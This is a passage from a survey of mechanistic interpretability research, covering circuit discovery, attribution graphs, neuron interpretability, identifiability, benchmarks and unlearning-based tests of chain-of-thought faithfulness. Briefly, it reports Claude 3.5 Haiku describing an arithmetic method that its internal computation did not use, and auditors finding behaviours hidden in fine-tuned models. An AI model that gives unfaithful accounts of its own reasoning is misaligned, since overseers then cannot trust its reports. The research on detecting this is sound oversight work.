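Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied to Makelov's paper that its definition of an illusion is too broad. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues attributed the illusions in GPT-2 to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the directions.

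The three-unit network supports the first point. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could describe its hidden state along different axes, one of which is the suspicious diagonal. On those axes, the diagonal carries the signal, while one of the other two directions is ignored and the other is dormant. Unit 3, supposedly the genuine carrier, is then a mixture of the ignored and dormant directions. Nothing in the network's behaviour favours one description over the other, so the diagonal is an illusion only if one treats single units as the real parts.

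Makelov and colleagues answer that the division into parts is less arbitrary in a transformer. Redrawing the parts so that the MLP direction counts as genuine would mean mixing one layer's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them, and there is much evidence that heads and MLP layers do different jobs. They also consider whether the MLP layer holds two copies of the signal that cancel, which patching one direction would separate. They think this unlikely, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence of what the layer has learned.

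The two groups disagree less about the numbers than it seems, because they apply different but reasonable standards for success. By Geiger and colleagues' standard, the MLP direction fails because it flips only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share such a signal, so one that consistently shifts half of the preference deserves attention.

Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping along a direction can produce the correct output even if that direction does not carry the variable in ordinary runs. The reply to their paper showed that a direction can stop working when the part that later layers do not read is removed, without necessarily being spurious. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, which can avoid much of the problem. At a given token and layer, every earlier contribution has to pass through the residual stream,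 so no parallel route within that position can bypass the patch.

### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raised the more basic problem that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. They proved that if researchers allow maps of any complexity, they can map any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

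The proof assumes that every input leaves a distinct state at the chosen layer. A sufficiently flexible map can then identify the input from the state and look up the value that each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can pick out a state that leads the network to the answer the algorithm predicts. The agreement is perfect, but the map itself has computed the algorithm's variables. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in an experiment with randomly initialised language models, which can't do the indirect-object task.

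This does not refute results that use rotations, which are far less flexible. The rival algorithm failed in the equality network, so at least there, a rotation can't match every algorithm a researcher proposes. But Geiger and colleagues had already seen a mild form of the problem when they ran DAS on untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS achieved nothing in small networks, but accuracy rose in those with hidden layers far wider than their 16-dimensional input. They took the failure in small networks as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure. The rise in wide ones is a reason for caution with language models, which are also very wide.

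An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how flexible the map was and how well the same search does on a network with random weights. Limiting the map to rotations rests on the assumption that models represent variables as directions, which the test can't confirm. Even with a suitable limit, a perfect score doesn't rule out that a different algorithm would score equally well.

### Sparse features and the circuits between them

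DAS requires a hypothesis from the start. Another approach is to first break a model's states into readable units, then test which ones matter. Neurons seemed to be bad candidates because many respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover those directions as features.

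In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used such features as the components of a circuit. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, as in attribution patching, and kept the features with the strongest effects. An autoencoder never reconstructs a state exactly, so they also kept the leftover error as a component. The features and the error together still summed to the original state. In one application, they studied a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but relied partly on gender. They read the features in its circuit and switched off those that concerned gender, which made the classifier more accurate on biographies where gender was no clue to profession. Interpreting the features had let the researchers predict the effect of removing them, which is better evidence that the labels are right than how plausible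 they sound.

Researchers can mislabel a feature if they look only at the texts that activate it. In an example from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, three features all seem to be about blue when a model is about to answer "blue". Their effects on later parts of the model suggest that one represents the colour blue, another represents the red-green-blue colour system, and the third represents colour in general. Inhibiting the feature for blue changed the answer to "red", but inhibiting either of the others did not change it.

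Some researchers now describe activations in whole sentences instead of short labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a system to do this without labelled examples. A sentence is easier than a list of features to compare with a step of reasoning, but it also makes more claims, and each claim needs its own intervention to show that the model uses what the sentence describes.

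### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced the attribution graph, which shows how features affect one another on a single prompt. They first trained a sparse substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of features that read from the residual stream and write to it. For each prompt, they held the attention weights fixed at their ordinary values, so that each feature's direct effect on a later one was a simple product. They removed the weaker connections, grouped similar features by hand, and tested the resulting diagram by changing features in the original model.

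*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates a group of Texas features, which promote "Austin" together with features for capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas features are close to a readable reasoning step, because they correspond to "Dallas is in Texas" and replacing them changes the answer as that step implies. The match is partial, because the graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

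Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was readable and arithmetically correct, but it didn't match the graph. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, while the other worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. It wrote this explanation after answering, so the example doesn't cover reasoning written before an answer, which can affect that answer and needs a separate test.

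Lindsey and colleagues report that, in their own judgement, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases, they add, capture only a small part of what the model does. The method holds attention fixed, as RelP does, so a graph can't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another. The graphs also contain error terms where the features fail to reproduce the original activity, and they omit features that were suppressed and so are inactive. Grouping features by hand adds further interpretation to the diagram.

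### The return to neurons in late 2026

If neurons are readable, researchers don't need a substitute network, which brings its own errors. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced the idea. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included.

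Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, later studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by just 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the damage caused by removing it, relative to the most such a repair could achieve.

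The repair test is more demanding because a simulated activation has to perform the neuron's function in the running model, whereas telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy. However, the repair test covers only the strong activations, and both results come from one model.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the measure of sparsity to 23 open models. For each one, the study found how many neurons the model had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because larger models have so many more. In Goodfire's own model, ranking all the active neurons together, including those that Goodfire had left untouched, raised the necessary share from 7.8% to 12%.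 None of this contradicts the claim that single neurons are readable. It does mean that a complete account of one prediction could involve far more neurons than anyone can read, and that choosing the few that matter for a given answer still requires interventions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows programme, interprets neurons by what they contribute to the output rather than by when they activate. Each MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the John of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", a connection that an automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention. In about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron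 contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one role, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different prompts.

They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Patching neurons one at a time could therefore miss them, as with an OR gate. Even if each neuron is readable in the sense of having a clear meaning, the computation may not be readable as a single sequence of steps that a person could check against the model's written reasoning, because the fact can reach the output by several routes at once.

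Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen for their meaning steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models.

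### Finding out whether a model plans a rhyme

Rhyme is a concept that is easy to state in advance. To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first, and it might choose that word before starting the line. Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed features for possible rhyming words at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

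Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used only probes and activation patching to look for the same behaviour in the open Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. One prompt begins "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the model has to write the next line. At least in the largest model of each family, linear probes predicted the rhyming word much better from the state at the line break than from the states just after it, which looks like planning.

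They then patched in states from a version of the prompt that ended in "fear", either at the last word or at the line break, and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear" instead. Patching the last word in the early layers is almost the same as editing the prompt, so they wanted to know whether the effect would move to the line break in later layers. The table shows the share of lines that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at one position, averaged over five pairs of prompts.

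| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had almost no effect at any size or layer. When producing a rhyme, these models seem to attend to the last word of the first line and not use the rhyme information that the probes found at the line break. Gemma-3-27B was the only exception among the 14 models. When Ma and Rui patched it one layer at a time, the effect at the last word of the first line fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect at the line break rose, reaching 63% at layer 33.

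They traced this transfer to five attention heads that read the last word from the line break. Path patching through only those heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching through random sets of heads had no effect. Patching any one head alone had no measurable effect.

With only five pairs of prompts, the exact percentages are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%), but the difference between the models is far larger than this uncertainty. The null results don't rule out planning in the other models. The patch changed the state at the line break but left the last word unchanged, so a model that used both and gave priority to the last word would produce the same result. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch copied the entire state at the line break, so the result shows that this state determines the rhyme, but not whether the model has already selected a particular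 word or only a sound.

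## Whether the same method finds the same mechanism twice, since 2024

Ma and Rui traced rhyme planning in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, using a handful of prompts. Someone who repeated the search with other prompts might find other heads. If the original sample was too small, using more prompts would resolve the difference. But if several sets of heads pass the same tests equally well, even unlimited prompts would not single out one set. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely, and researchers have begun to ask whether mechanisms are identifiable in this sense.

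### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses networks small enough to check every possibility. Researchers trained one to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They then looked for explanations in both of the usual ways.

Starting from circuits, they tried every combination of neurons and connections and found 85 that still gave the right answer on all the test inputs. They then listed the ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates whose values match the neurons' activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Starting from algorithms, they took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for neurons that behave like each formula's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. Both formulas could be matched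 to neurons with 100% accuracy, in 159 different ways altogether.

There are so many circuits because the network has more neurons than XOR needs, and several routes can carry the answer. There are many readings because no rule fixes which activations count as true and which as false. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as true, and AND if only those above 0.7 do.

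The raw counts probably overstate the variety, since a working circuit with a harmless connection added counts as another circuit. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The ambiguity also grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. In a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

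Nobody can run such a count on a language model. Training one small network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so a language model, which learns a huge number of tasks, may have fewer competing explanations than these toy networks. But language models also contain duplicate routes, such as the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit.

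More demanding tests can narrow the choice of circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal network that copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A circuit with A alone, B alone or both reproduces every output, and preferring small circuits leaves a tie between A and B. If A is set to true while the input is false, the full network outputs "true" but the circuit with only B outputs "false", so that circuit fails. The same test on B eliminates the circuit with only A. This works because the researcher already knows which units to change. In a large network, finding the interventions that separate the candidate circuits is an unsolved problem.

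### Redrawing the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change in practice. They studied edge attribution patching, mainly the version with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts.

The first measurements were of exact effects in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For plain gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts can still give a precise estimate. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error of an average over 1,000 prompts is about 3% of the mean. But the circuit built from these averages can still change, because many edges can have similar scores near the cut-off, and a slight shift in scores changes which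 ones are included.

Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits by dividing the number of edges found in both by the number found in at least one. Two circuits of 20 edges each, with 14 in common, would score 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

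| What changed between searches | Overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn at random from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, redrawing the same prompts changed a circuit more than rewording them did. The rows may not be comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks.

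The method's settings could matter even more. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combined scores and what replaced the removed activations. One combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Yet the two circuits had almost the same error, 19% and 20%. The lowest overlap, 0.071 on indirect objects, is less worrying because the two circuits, of six and nine edges, disagreed with the model on more than two thirds of prompts, so neither had captured the behaviour.

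Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges. They also point out that instability does not prove non-identifiability, since some of it may come from small samples or bad estimates.

Better estimates remove some of this variation. The standard method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an activation, as if the activation moved evenly from one prompt's value to the other's. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 and then to 1, and the gradient is 2 at the start of the first step and 0 at the start of the second.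 The standard score is 1 × 1 = 1, while theirs is 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. They tested both methods on separate samples of 1,000 prompts, across four models and three tasks. Circuits found from different samples generally overlapped at least as much with their method as with the standard one, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

### One task, several circuits

A better score did not resolve the differences between circuits from different sentence templates. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that posed the same task in different wordings. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

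This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before building a circuit. If the dataset mixes templates, the average can be stable even though it combines several circuits, none of which the model uses for every prompt.

In practice, an intervention may fail on new wordings. Wu and colleagues patched a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one prompt, but on another prompt the model favoured singular verbs. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. That follows only if new phrasings keep leading to new circuits. Two groups of templates for subject-verb agreement suggest that there could be far fewer circuits than phrasings.

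They are less concerned about the extreme faithfulness scores that Miller and colleagues had reported for individual prompts. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed the ideal score of 1 by 0.267, and a larger circuit missed it by about 80. Such scores mostly came from prompt pairs that barely changed the full model's output. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts, but dividing it by the small change in output had inflated the scores.

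### Circuits with guarantees

Two papers from early 2026 aim to prove stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adapts randomized smoothing by repeating the analysis on many copies of the dataset, each with random examples deleted, and keeping the results that hold up across them. The method abstains on components whose membership in the circuit is too uncertain, and it certifies that the resulting circuit would stay the same after any edit to the dataset up to a set size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove that a circuit matches the model over a continuous range of inputs or patched values, whereas ordinary tests check only samples. It also provides guarantees about several kinds of minimality.

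These guarantees address the doubts about sampling but not those about uniqueness. In the network that outputs A OR B, a method that always returned A would be stable, and a proof that A alone reproduces every output would be correct, even though B alone would reproduce them too.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for those that would pass by chance.

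A patching heatmap also involves many comparisons, one for each combination of layer and token position. A 15-token prompt in GPT-2 small gives 12 × 15 = 180. If no cell had a real effect and a researcher tested each at the usual 5% level, about nine would appear significant by chance. Separate maps for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs raise the count to 540 and the expected false positives to 27. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.03% for 180 cells. This problem affects claims about prompts in general, since an exact patch on a single prompt has no sampling error. A large effect that is consistent across prompts would easily remain significant after the correction.

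*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* focuses more on a problem that no such correction removes. An analysis can produce a plausible explanation of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In one experiment, probes at every layer of BERT did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

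The paper's experiments cover only correlations and probes. For causal methods, it relies on earlier work, including the toy-network counts and the nonlinear maps that reached perfect accuracy on untrained language models. Patching doesn't always fail this way. The gender bias that Vig and colleagues measured in GPT-2 almost disappeared in a copy with random weights. The risk of this failure seems greatest when the method searches many possible explanations.

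The proposed safeguard is to run the whole analysis again on control networks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of controls)

If a circuit scores 0.8 for faithfulness and the same search reaches 0.8 in 3 of 100 random networks, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 controls, the lowest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute. The choice of control determines what the result means. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising the layers above them tests whether those layers add anything. Other controls shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model.

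### Testing a circuit against other circuits

Another kind of control leaves the trained model alone and asks whether the chosen edges are special. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often, each winning between 40% and 60% of the time.
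- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should have no relation to the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it. The researchers applied a Bonferroni correction here because they tested many edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
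| Two compiled Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing A B … A with B) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, so a pass may only mean that the test was too weak to find a fault. Failures are more informative. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

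In a more lenient test, though, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues also tested necessity by replacing activations with those from a corrupted prompt. Ablating either circuit this way did more damage than ablating the entire model. They concluded that a circuit should not be judged only by the damage from removing it.

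### A common benchmark

Some methods may find better circuits than others, even if every circuit is imperfect. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on four tasks: identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering simple multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. It uses four ordinary language models and a fifth trained to contain a known circuit.

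In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of various sizes, and the benchmark plots their faithfulness against size. One score is the area between that curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. For the model with the known circuit, the score is the area under the ROC curve, so 1 is best.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B | Known circuit (1 is best) |
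|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| With gradients averaged over blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| With gradients averaged over blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

Averaging gradients over blended prompts did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small, perhaps because it is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests one edge at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. Only the last column measures whether a method found the right edges. In the other columns, any circuit that works scores well, so two methods could both do well with different circuits.

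The other track tests how well methods locate a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy. It adds a task about the country, continent and language of cities. The figures below are averages over the layers of Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Position of the right choice | Carried 1 | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 78% | 52% | 54% |
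| Selected entries of the original vector | 57% | 52% | 52% |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 56% | 41% | 51% |
| The whole vector | 49% | 35% | 48% |

DAS, which learns the directions to swap, performed best on most variables. Sparse autoencoder features did no better overall than the entries of the original vector, even though the technique is meant to find more meaningful units.

A shared task later in 2025 invited other teams to improve on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten methods from four teams and finds no clear winner. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods. Another resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. Measured by distance from perfect faithfulness, where lower is better, that method matched or beat the best existing score in four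 of the nine combinations of model and task it tried, and came within 0.03 of it in four others. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best existing method.

The averaging team led on the benchmark's other circuit score, the area under the faithfulness curve, with 2.43 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. This means that, on average, the circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. The score is good if the aim is to find components that help with the task, but it suggests that the circuits don't accurately represent what the full model does.

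In the variable track, adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised its accuracy on the variable for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a map this flexible may have learned the variable itself rather than found it in the model, and they ask for further controls.

### Is a useful location enough?

Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* itself raises the possibility that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. Wu, Geiger and colleagues had similarly argued, in the earlier dispute over interpretability illusions, that a direction found by DAS remains useful for prediction and control.

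In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and would measure progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for practical safety problems. The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only after those fail. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to work on safety problems in today's models. By this standard, a patching result has to help with a task that simpler methods cannot solve, whether or not another circuit would have worked equally well.

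*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes this approach, arguing that the work that survives will be what beat simpler methods rather than what produced understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook but points out that even a test of usefulness can reward chance findings if it lacks a control or an error estimate.

How much it matters whether a mechanism is unique depends on how the finding will be used. To change a model's answer, a researcher needs only one location that works. To remove dangerous knowledge, the researcher has to disable every route to it. To check a written reasoning step against the model's computation, the researcher has to rule out incompatible algorithms, because a match proves little if one of them passes the same test.

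## Changing the weights instead: unlearning a reasoning step, since 2025

Editing a written reasoning step leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged. For example, when asked whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Llama-3-8B writes that being a skilled rapper doesn't make him good at maths. If a researcher deleted that sentence, the same knowledge could still influence the model's answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore try to remove the knowledge from the weights.

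### Making a model forget one sentence

Their framework for measuring parametric faithfulness has two stages. A researcher first changes the weights to remove the content of one reasoning step and checks that the change was precise, then compares the altered model's answers or reasoning with the original's. Their own version, called FUR (Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps), works as follows:

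1. Ask a multiple-choice question with and without written reasoning, and keep it only if the two answers agree.
2. Split the reasoning into sentences and drop any with fewer than two content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers).
3. Train a copy of the model, in five passes, to make the content words of one sentence less likely given the text before them. At the same time, train it to keep its original predictions on four sentences of reasoning about other questions.
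4. Check that the sentence has become less likely and that answers to other questions have stayed the same.
5. Ask the altered model the original question again, without written reasoning.
6. Go back to the original weights and repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other sentences.

Step 5 leaves out written reasoning because the altered model would probably write different reasoning. A new answer could then come from that reasoning instead of the missing knowledge.

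The simplest way to make a model forget a word is to run ordinary training in reverse, but nothing limits how far this goes, and it often ruins the model. Tutek and colleagues use negative preference optimisation instead, which has this loss for each word:

loss = (2/β) × ln(1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the word's current probability divided by its original one, and β is 0.1. The slope of this loss, 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), measures how strongly training pushes down the word's log-probability. It starts at 1, then falls to 0.77 when the word is a hundred times less likely than it was originally and to 0.18 when it is ten billion times less likely. With reversed training, it would stay at 1.

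Two measures show whether the forgetting worked. Efficacy is the percentage fall in the sentence's probability, and specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same dataset that keep their answers. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each pass moves the weights, improves one measure but worsens the other. For each model and dataset, Tutek and colleagues chose the rate that gave the highest efficacy while keeping specificity at about 95% or more. For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, efficacy averaged 43.2% and specificity 98.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

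### The hard score and the soft score

The hard score applies to a whole reasoning text, and the soft score to one sentence:

hard score = 1 if forgetting any one sentence changes the answer, and 0 otherwise

soft score = probability of the original answer before forgetting − its probability afterwards

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 70%. Making the model forget each of three sentences separately changes this to 65%, 30% and 75%, so their soft scores are 0.05, 0.40 and −0.05. If another answer becomes the most probable after the model forgets the second sentence, the hard score is 1. Tutek and colleagues consider one such sentence enough to show that the text captures the gist of the model's reasoning. This standard is generous, since a text with one genuine step and five invented ones would pass.

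Tutek and colleagues describe the average hard score as a lower bound on the share of texts that are faithful. An unchanged answer may mean that the text was unfaithful, that the training failed to remove the knowledge, or that the model reached the same answer by another route, as in an OR gate. Some faithful texts will therefore score 0. The bound also requires that no unfaithful text scores 1, so every changed answer must result from losing the sentence's content. They state this condition, but their checks don't establish it.

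### How often the answer changed

The experiments covered four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets, and compared unlearning with a text-editing test in which GPT-4o mini inserted a mistake into one reasoning step. The table gives the share of questions on which the model's answer changed, for five of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | After unlearning a step | After a mistake in the text |
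|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 85.7% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B, OpenbookQA | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Sports | 29.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3, StrategyQA | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Unlearning changed more answers than text editing in 15 of the 20 combinations, and Tutek and colleagues suggest that text editing may underestimate faithfulness. But the comparison depends on how strong each intervention is. For Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where text editing changed more answers, unlearning had an efficacy of only 18.7%. In a trial on 30 questions, a higher learning rate raised efficacy to 39.6% and changed 53.3% of the answers, though specificity fell to 92.8%. The original low score may therefore reflect weak forgetting more than Phi-3's reasoning.

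Similar trials with Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge show how much the score depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 6.7% |
| 0.000005 | 13.1% | 98.9% | 20.0% |
| 0.00001 (chosen) | 35.2% | 97.6% | 46.7% |
| 0.00003 | 66.0% | 91.2% | 60.0% |
| 0.00005 | 75.7% | 81.2% | 70.0% |

Across all models, datasets and learning rates, efficacy and the hard score correlated at 0.889. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning is generally faithful, and expect more precise unlearning to reveal more faithfulness. But the same correlation would appear if stronger training changed more answers regardless of what the sentence said.

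They also examined whether the altered models reasoned differently. They selected cases in which the model gave the same new answer with and without reasoning, and asked GPT-4o mini whether the old and new reasoning supported different answers. It judged that they did in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A high figure was likely because the model's answer after reasoning had already changed in all the selected cases.

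### Forgetting an irrelevant sentence

Tutek and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award for this work at EMNLP 2025, but the test still needed a control. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) added two controls. In one, the model unlearns a sentence of similar length from the reasoning about another question, chosen to share as few content words as possible with the original. In the other, it unlearns the original sentence with its words shuffled.

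One question is which object refracts light, and the model picks eyeglasses. Unlearning the sentence that calls eyeglasses a great example changed the answer, as did unlearning a sentence about things taking decades to decompose. The table gives the share of changed answers, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Original sentence | Shuffled words | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6% | 51.0% | 45.6% |
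| Llama-3-8B | 36.3% | 24.7% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 22.8% | 20.4% | 20.9% |

In the 70-billion-parameter model, unlearning an irrelevant sentence had almost as much effect as unlearning the real one, and on StrategyQA it had more (29.7% against 25.0%).

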